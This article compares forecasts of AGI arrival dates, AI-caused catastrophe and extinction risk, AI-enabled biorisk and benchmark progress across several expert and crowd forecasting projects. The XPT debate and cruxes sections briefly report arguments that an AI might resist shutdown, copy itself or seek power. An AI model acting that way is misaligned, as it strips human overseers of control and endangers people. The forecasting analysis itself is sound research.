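| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
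| ESPAI researchers, October 2023 | HLMI | About 2032 | 2047 | Not given |

LEAP's experts and superforecasters give dates three years apart, and the superforecasters' date is now the earlier one. Both dates are far from the Metaculus crowd's. The experts' middle range starts in 2039, more than two years after the crowd's range for general AI ends, so the two ranges do not overlap.

The crowd's exact date deserves less weight than the gap between it and the panel's date. 80,000 Hours reports that the crowd's median date for general AI was 2033 in February 2026, so it moved by more than two years within a few months. Even then, it would have been 14 years earlier than the date from LEAP's superforecasters.

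Some forecasters who specialise in AI have since adopted even earlier dates. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Later that month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global risks, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. These are small groups of specialists. The LEAP panel and the Metaculus crowd gave the dates in the table before either announcement.

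### Converting LEAP's date

LEAP's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the Metaculus dates do not. Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by their 80% chance of AGI before 2100 makes the two comparable:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Linear interpolation between these points gives the experts' overall chance of AGI as 25% by about 2042 and 50% by about 2057. The superforecasters' overall median is probably in the mid-2050s, if they are about as unsure of the timing as the experts. By this estimate, the experts' median is about 27 years later than the crowd's.

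How far off such a result could be depends on how each person's two answers go together. Suppose a panel has three experts, who give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100. Their conditional chances for 2050 are 80%, 50% and 20%, but these could belong to the experts in different orders:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2100 | 95% | 80% | 30% | 80% |
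| By 2050 if so, first case | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Overall by 2050, first case | 76% | 40% | 6% | 40% |
| By 2050 if so, second case | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Overall by 2050, second case | 76% | 16% | 15% | 16% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40% in both cases. That figure is correct in the first case, where the experts who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest, but far too high in the second. A real panel is probably closer to the first case, because someone who expects fast progress has reason to give both a higher probability and an earlier date.

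A better method would fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, as ESPAI does. However, Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. For LEAP, each curve would have to level off at that person's probability of AGI.

### Why the Metaculus crowd is earlier

Differences in definition could explain more of the gap in 2026 than in 2022, because LEAP and Metaculus forecasters no longer answer closely matched questions. 80,000 Hours points out that Metaculus' criteria for general AI don't cover long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs. LEAP's definition requires a system to be able to do nearly all remote work.

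Other LEAP answers suggest that the panel considers LEAP's definition of AGI demanding. Panellists also rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach the top two levels, which he illustrates with agriculture and the rise of humans. Yet their overall chance of AGI by 2039 is only about 20%. Some experts evidently think AI could change society as much as agriculture did without first meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

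However, the Metaculus crowd seems to expect AI that can do much more than pass a few tests. Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Counting from September 2027, superintelligence would arrive in January 2030, several months before their date for general AI. Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,800 for weakly general AI. On another question, 28 forecasters expected 39.7% of working-age Americans to have jobs five years after AGI, compared with about 60% in recent years. If these forecasters are typical, the crowd expects AI to displace workers on a large scale by the mid-2030s.

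AI Digest's open annual survey is a better test because its definition is close to ESPAI's. It asked about HLMI, meaning AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 2030 as the median answer among people who made forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that about 90% of the same respondents expected HLMI by 2040. The researchers surveyed for ESPAI had given 2047.

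The definitions still differ, since "cognitive" leaves out physical work such as plumbing and surgery, and AI Digest's respondents answered more than a year later. But even with a demanding definition, they gave almost the same date as the Metaculus crowd gives for its list of tests, rather than one closer to 2050. Like that crowd, they chose to spend their time forecasting AI.

Who takes part therefore seems to affect the dates more than how the question is worded. Forecasts from Samotsvety, a team whose members have strong forecasting records and a particular interest in AI, support this. Hadshar notes that in January 2023 the team gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. Three months earlier, the XPT's superforecasters had put the chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists at 1% by 2030 and 21% by 2050. Samotsvety used a different definition of AGI, and ChatGPT came out between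 the two forecasts, but neither seems enough to explain the gap between 1% and 31%. Skill at short-range forecasting doesn't explain it either, since both groups had it.

The early dates come from the projects whose forecasters volunteer. People come to Metaculus and AI Digest on their own, and anyone who thinks AGI is near has a stronger reason to answer a question about it and to return to update the answer. The organisers of ESPAI and LEAP approached people individually and paid them. Working on AI doesn't explain the early dates, since ESPAI's respondents all publish AI research and LEAP's experts study AI, build it or work on policy for it.

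ESPAI has selection problems too, but probably not large ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that it may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make its dates too early. AI Impacts found a bias in the other direction, since people who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about one respondent in ten said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

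The volunteers may give early dates because they follow AI closely and notice progress before others do, or because they spend too much time with people who already expect AGI soon, which would bias them. Either would produce the same dates, so the only way to tell is to check how accurate their forecasts were on questions that have already resolved.

The groups also reason differently about the past. To estimate a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in similar cases, forecasters have to decide which cases are similar. XPT teams that argued for late dates pointed to the poor record of earlier predictions about advanced AI, including those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and some thought that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI in general. They added that war, recession or deliberate restrictions could delay development, and that the last part of the problem might be the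 hardest. Those who argued for early dates relied on the rapid progress of the previous decade, but others replied that this gave too much weight to recent years.

Superforecasters expected slower growth even within a model that extrapolates from trends. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, built a model of when developers could afford enough computing power to train a transformative AI system. Hadshar reports that when the institute replaced some of Cotra's inputs with superforecasters' forecasts and left the rest unchanged, the chance that enough computing power would be available by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%.

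By 2026 the disagreement had shifted to what the trends imply for AGI. In LEAP's eighth wave, superforecasters expected AI to achieve 80% success by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, and experts expected this by 2030. Both groups expected AGI about twenty years after that milestone. This gap fits the older argument that the last part is the hardest. It is also where both groups differ most from the Metaculus crowd, which expects general AI in 2030, the same year the experts expect AI to reach the software milestone.

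### Could AI speed up its own development?

AI taking over AI research is one way to get from good software agents to AGI in a few years instead of twenty. In 2025 METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, ran a pilot study on this with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029.

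The study measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. A threefold acceleration means effective compute grows as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year during those two years.

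Experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. The two groups almost agreed when they assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median was then 20.5%, and the superforecasters' was 18%.

The two superforecaster figures also put an upper limit on how likely they thought such AI was. If someone puts the chance of acceleration at 8% overall, and at 18% if AI can do the projects, the chance they give to AI being able to do them can be at most 8/18, or 44%. The experts' figures set almost no limit. METR concluded that seeing how AI performs on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Results on research tasks of about a day would not help much, because many participants already expected AI to outperform people on those by 2027.

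These numbers come from 18 participants, so they are only suggestive. All eight experts had some experience forecasting AI, but only one had a doctorate in computer science. On several questions, participants' answers differed by a factor of a thousand or more.

More recent evidence makes the superforecasters' 8% look low. Lifland and colleagues report that METR has since estimated that the AI developer Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. That estimate is much of the way to a threefold acceleration, although one company's current pace does not resolve a question about two years of growth in effective compute.

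The pilot's participants disagreed far more about the effects of such an acceleration. They considered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether it implied AGI, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent most of the extreme effects.

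## How far apart are they on the risk of catastrophe?

The XPT's superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while its AI experts put it at 3%, about eight times as high. Metaculus forecasters have since given about 2%. AI researchers in ESPAI gave 5% or 10%, but for a wider set of outcomes over a longer period. Nobody can yet check these forecasts against an outcome, and estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on the answer format.

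### The estimates

In the XPT, an AI catastrophe meant that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar gives the medians for three dates:

| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
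| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

(Since 88 superforecasters answered, the correct head count for the tournament must be the one that Williams gives, with 89 superforecasters and not 80.)

The relative gap is smaller for later deadlines. The experts' extinction estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. The factor of eight is imprecise. Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts', which overlap slightly. These intervals show how much each median might change with a different sample of similar people, not how unsure each person was.

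Working on AI does not fully explain the higher estimates. Specialists in nuclear and biological risk put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, and general existential-risk specialists put it at 4.75%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests a broader difference in outlook. About 42% of the experts had also attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

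Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. Despite the superforecasters' low estimates for AI, both they and the experts gave it the largest share when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

ESPAI's questions covered different events. In 2023 respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, the same as in 2016 and 2022, and the mean was 9%, down from 14% in 2022.

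Each respondent also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This description covers a future in which billions of people survive but have lost control to AI, which would not count as extinction in the XPT. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

Two of those wordings show how easily such a median can move. One group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause this outcome, and its median was 5%. Another estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause it, and its median was 10%, although the second event is one way for the first to happen and so cannot be more likely. The groups' answers differed less than their medians suggest, since 47% of the first group and 51% of the second gave at least 10%. Because people favour round numbers, that difference of four percentage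 points was enough to double the median.

A Metaculus question posted in 2024 asks, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* The community prediction was 2% in October 2025, from 142 forecasters, and 1% in mid-2026, from 168. Another Metaculus question, closer to the XPT's, asks whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The community prediction was 2% in October 2025, from only 76 forecasters.

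A low median can hide a lot of disagreement. When Metaculus' question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* had 70 forecasters, the median forecast was 1.0% and the mean was 13.2%. If all 70 forecasts counted equally, the higher half must have averaged about 25%.

Combining different Metaculus questions can also give very different estimates of the risk. Hadshar cites a Metaculus figure of 3.99% for an AI failure that reduces the population by more than 10% by 2100, between the superforecasters' 2.13% and the experts' 12%. But Metaculus forecasters have also given a 35% chance that the population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), they gave a 30% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe happened. Multiplying these gives 10.5%, close to the AI experts' figure. The forecasts come from different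 dates and different sets of forecasters, and Metaculus doesn't require forecasts on different questions to be consistent.

The severity of such a catastrophe is just as uncertain. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) added a question on whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by at least 95%. The forecast was 45% when 241 people had answered, but the page for Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) shows 26% with 299 people. Multiplied by the 3.99% chance of such a catastrophe, these forecasts imply a near-extinction risk of 1.8% or 1.0%.

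The blog post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* says that Metaculus forecasts of extinction seem to contradict each other. On one question, forecasters gave extinction by 2100 a 0.3% chance, while forecasts on the Ragnarök questions implied a 12% chance of losing more than 95% of humanity, or 3.7% using the site's former skill-weighted model. These are different events, because a 95% loss would still leave about 400 million people. Metaculus forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years of the population falling below that number, so the 3.7% implies an extinction risk of about 0.8%, and the 12% implies 2.7%. The 0.8% is close to the 1% that forecasters have given more recently on a question by jzima (2017) about extinction from any cause by 2100.

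### How much the AGI dates explain

Superforecasters expected advanced AI later than experts did, so they also allowed less time for it to do harm before 2100. The XPT's follow-up survey tested how much this mattered by asking participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070:

| Forecasters | AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 |
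|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 3% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% | 7% |

The first column differs from the tournament's medians because it includes only people who completed the follow-up. The questions for the other two columns did not specify that AI had to be the cause.

Assuming the same date for AGI reduced the gap only from ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen after AGI arrived. Extending the forecast period by a century narrowed the gap more, because superforecasters tripled their estimate while the experts hardly changed theirs.

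Forecasters who expect AGI early do not always give high estimates of extinction risk. The Metaculus crowd expects AGI much sooner than the superforecasters did, but both put the risk of extinction at 1%. The crowd's estimate covers only the five years after AGI, while the superforecasters' covers the period to 2100, so the crowd may still expect more risk per year.

### Why four months of argument changed so little

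The Forecasting Research Institute found that few XPT participants changed their minds during the four-month tournament, even among the most active and despite rewards for persuading others.

The teams disagreed about whether an advanced AI could kill everyone, and whether it would have a reason to. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that AI would gain little from the great effort of reaching them. They also expected people to defend themselves, and governments to keep AI away from critical systems. Others replied that AI would have many possible methods and might need to succeed only once. They said it might try to stop people from shutting it down, or use up resources that people need to live. None of these claims could be tested during the tournament.

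Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They suggest it is less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when no outcome is likely to embarrass them. They found that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

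The findings fit this explanation but do not establish it. Someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The findings also concern only one side, and the superforecasters changed their forecasts no more than the experts did.

Participants who commented on the announcement also blamed the format. They had argued through written comments, often with people they knew only by username, and one recalled that replies usually took more than a week. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, which left fewer people to make the experts' case.

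### The adversarial collaboration

The institute's next project removed some of these obstacles. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned group.

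Participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year.

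| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap does not show what superforecasters or experts in general think. The small change in their estimates is more informative, and misunderstanding does not explain it, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group's five-point fall was not entirely due to the debate. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

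Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change their views the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would be reassured if it was no. But the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Progress on most ordinary AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects mattered even less.

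This is partly because the two sides were waiting for different evidence. The questions most likely to change the sceptics' forecasts were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. The concerned group cared more about progress in *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both groups also thought it would be informative to know whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030.

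Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that threaten people, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

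Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. Sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being. These outcomes are much broader than existential catastrophe, so the closer agreement comes from both the longer period and the less extreme outcomes. Some sceptics also objected to the idea that they were not worried, and one described a 1% risk as high.

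Sceptics started their forecasts from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and they gave theory more weight. Evidence about the next few years has little effect on either starting point, which may be why the best crux closed only a twentieth of the gap between the two groups.

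### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the XPT. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample gave their estimates as "1 in X" after seeing ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

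| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

No news about AI would plausibly move a group this far. A likely explanation is that people asked for a percentage think of whole numbers from 1 to 99, so 1% feels like the lowest reasonable answer. The examples may also have lowered the later answers, since some were extremely rare events. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show how much each contributed. One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by showing one group the rare examples as percentages and another group common examples as odds.

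Changing the format even reverses the order of the groups. The graduates' estimate for AI was about five times the superforecasters' 0.38% when given as a percentage, but more than 100,000 times lower than 0.38% when given as odds.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on XPT participants, because experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, since the superforecasters gave 0.0001% (one in a million) for 2030 and so did not treat 1% as a minimum. But the institute had not run the experiment on either group, and even an effect a thousand times weaker would be large compared with the gap between the two groups.

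The experiment therefore casts most doubt on the absolute level of these estimates. The XPT, ESPAI and Metaculus all collected percentages, so a difference in format does not explain why they disagree. The percentage format could still contribute to the gap if some groups are more reluctant than others to go below 1%. ESPAI's medians may be the most affected, since the survey did not select respondents for forecasting skill. The order of the sources is more reliable than the ratios between their estimates, and a difference between 1% and 2% on Metaculus means very little.

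### Why nobody can score these forecasts

Most people who forecast the risk of extinction by 2100 will not live to see the outcome, and if humanity does go extinct, nobody will be left to resolve the question. Survival would be only weak evidence about which group was right, because both thought it very likely. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and the AI experts gave it 97%. Someone who had considered the two groups equally likely to be right would favour the superforecasters by only 50.7% to 49.3% if humanity survived to 2100.

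An open platform has a further problem, because its points have value only if somebody is alive to receive them. Under a log score, a forecaster who believes the risk is p and states q normally expects

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

which is highest when q equals p. If a score has no value after extinction, the first term disappears. What remains, (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is highest when q is zero, whatever the forecaster believes.

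Metaculus' scoring gives forecasters a reason to state a lower chance of extinction than they believe. If humanity survives, someone who believes the chance is 10% would get a Baseline score of about 85 on that question for answering 10% and about 99 for answering 1%. The heavy penalty for answering 1% applies only if humanity goes extinct, when scores would no longer matter to anyone. Many forecasters want to inform people more than they want points, though, and the early mean of 13.2% suggests that some ignored the incentive.

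The XPT used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting one another's forecasts, so that it could reward them without waiting until 2100. Among both superforecasters and experts, people who did well at this gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%.

If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events, these lower figures deserve more weight. But Hadshar explains that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so their advantage may come from familiarity. The Forecasting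 Research Institute can also compare risk estimates with accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved, but those are all short-range.

### AI and biological risk

Some forecasts of catastrophe depend on what AI can already do, which researchers can test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of specialists on a test of virology knowledge. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

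Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, describes the threshold as already crossed.

This error affects the risk estimate as well as the date. The experts estimated the risk at 0.3% on the assumption that AI was probably years away from the capability, and they put it at five times that level if AI had the capability. They also thought precautions could offset most of such an increase. In a scenario where AI gave many untrained people dangerous laboratory skills, they estimated the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies strengthened their safeguards and suppliers of genetic material had to screen orders.

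A later study found an error in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results of a trial testing whether AI helped beginners with laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025.

| | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and AI |
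|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. Superforecasters came closest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, but the groups were small, so the gaps between them are uncertain. The two studies suggest that forecasters expected AI to pass expert tests later than it did, and overestimated how much practical help it would give once it had. If so, the jump from 0.3% to 1.5% may have been too large for the models of 2025, because doing well on a test did not translate into helping beginners in a laboratory.

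Parry and colleagues asked the same people again about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates, which had ranged widely, also moved much closer together, unlike those of the two sides in the XPT. By then, participants had seen both the trial's result and one another's forecasts, so either could have caused the convergence.

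## Who was closer on the benchmark questions set in 2021 and 2022?

On MATH and MMLU, two tests of language models, Metaculus forecasters came closest to the results, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and the forecasters at Hypermind. Forecasters mostly erred by expecting slower progress than occurred. MATH consists of problems from competitions for strong American high-school students, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. Both tests are now too easy for leading models, so the scores are used here only to check the forecasts.

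### The contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose student Dan Hendrycks had led the work on both tests, commissioned a forecasting contest from Hypermind. Entrants gave a probability distribution for the best score that any AI model would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

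| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the forecasters answered. They expected it to almost double within a year. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, they thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. They forecast 52% for June 2025, and AI almost reached that level three years early.

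The size of the MATH error depended heavily on timing. Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on 29 June 2022, a day before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7%, although there was also an unpublished result of about 20%, mentioned in the Minerva paper. If Google had waited until July, the question would have resolved at about 7% and the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. The large error would then have been in their 2023 forecast of 21%.

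Two models from the AI company DeepMind beat the MMLU forecast, so the error doesn't depend on a single paper. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) lists Gopher at 60.0% in December 2021, already above the 57.1% that forecasters expected by June 2022, and Chinchilla at 67.5% in March 2022.

AI researchers would probably have done worse in 2021, but the evidence is informal. Steinhardt had called the forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 surprisingly high, and wasn't sure even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He believed most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. Sarma and colleagues summarise the contests as showing that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first, and that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year. But Steinhardt collected no formal forecasts from researchers in 2021,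 so the baseline for that improvement comes from conversations and his own recollection.

The contest is also weak evidence about superforecasters. Steinhardt and Planned Obsolescence both use that word for Hypermind's forecasters, who, unlike the XPT's superforecasters, did not have to qualify through earlier tournaments.

### The forecasts for June 2023

Steinhardt responded to the first results by publishing his own forecasts in July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his research group. Metaculus opened questions on the same benchmarks. Its *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* is meant to resolve identically to Hypermind's version, so this is a rare case of two platforms asking the same question. The medians below are from mid-July 2022.

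| Forecasters | MATH median | Where the result (69.6%) fell | MMLU median | Where the result (86.4%) fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd | 74% | Below the median | Close to Steinhardt's | Inside the expected range |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 41st percentile | 82% | 66th percentile |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | Inside the expected range | 72.5% | Far above the expected range |

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, considered the Metaculus crowd slightly better than himself. The crowd was a little more optimistic on both tests, and he had underestimated MMLU by more than he had overestimated MATH. He ranked Hypermind last because of its MMLU forecast, even though its contest closed on 14 August, a month after he and Metaculus made their forecasts. On MATH alone, he thought Hypermind did better because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result.

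Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* now displays a median of 86.6%, almost exactly the result, and an interquartile range of 85.6% to 87.9%. These figures are separate from the crowd's July median for MMLU and must be late readings, probably from after OpenAI announced GPT-4's score of 86.4%.

Steinhardt and the crowd nearly tied partly because he moved his forecast toward the crowd's. His first median for MATH was 71%, and he raised it to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus forecast was 74%. The change moved him further from the eventual answer, and it means his forecast was not an independent check on the crowd's.

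The MATH rules also left ambiguous cases to him, and he admitted that it was "perhaps a bit sketchy" to forecast and resolve the same question. The 69.6% came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper about a version of GPT-4 with extra mathematical training. A further method in that paper added about 10 points, but it did not count because its developers had used training data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, the result would have been about 80%, above everyone's median. Metaculus would have been the closest of the three and Hypermind about 16 points too low.

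Steinhardt then added the two XPT groups to the comparison. He ranked Metaculus about level with himself, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and Hypermind. The positions of Metaculus, Steinhardt and Hypermind rest on two questions about 2023, but those of the XPT groups rest on forecasts for a different year, which nobody could yet score.

### The XPT forecasts, now that the answers are known

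The XPT forecasts were for scores in 2024 and 2030, and Steinhardt was writing in the summer of 2023, so he used Metaculus' forecasts for 2024 in place of the actual results. On 2 August 2023, their medians were 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU. He then checked how likely Metaculus forecasters thought a result above each group's 95th percentile was. If a group is well calibrated, results should exceed its 95th percentile only one time in twenty.

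| Forecasters in 2022 | Chance of MATH exceeding their 95th percentile | Chance of MMLU exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | Not given |

This test favours Metaculus, because its forecasters had seen nearly a year of news that XPT participants had not, including the release of GPT-4. It can only measure how far the other groups were from the crowd's later opinion.

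In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the XPT forecasts against what had happened. It reported the probability each group had assigned to the outcome, which for a benchmark presumably means the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. QuALITY, the third benchmark, tests models on multiple-choice questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
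|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A well-calibrated group would average about 50% on a measure like this over many unrelated questions, because results would fall above its median as often as below. Both groups were too low on every line. The experts gave the outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so this part of Steinhardt's ranking holds up. (Over all the XPT questions that have resolved, most of them not about AI, the two groups were about equally accurate.)

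The superforecasters did better than Metaculus had expected. Metaculus had given a 50% chance that the MMLU result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile. The institute's percentages are all above 5%, so if they describe the same curves that Steinhardt examined, no benchmark result exceeded either group's 95th percentile.

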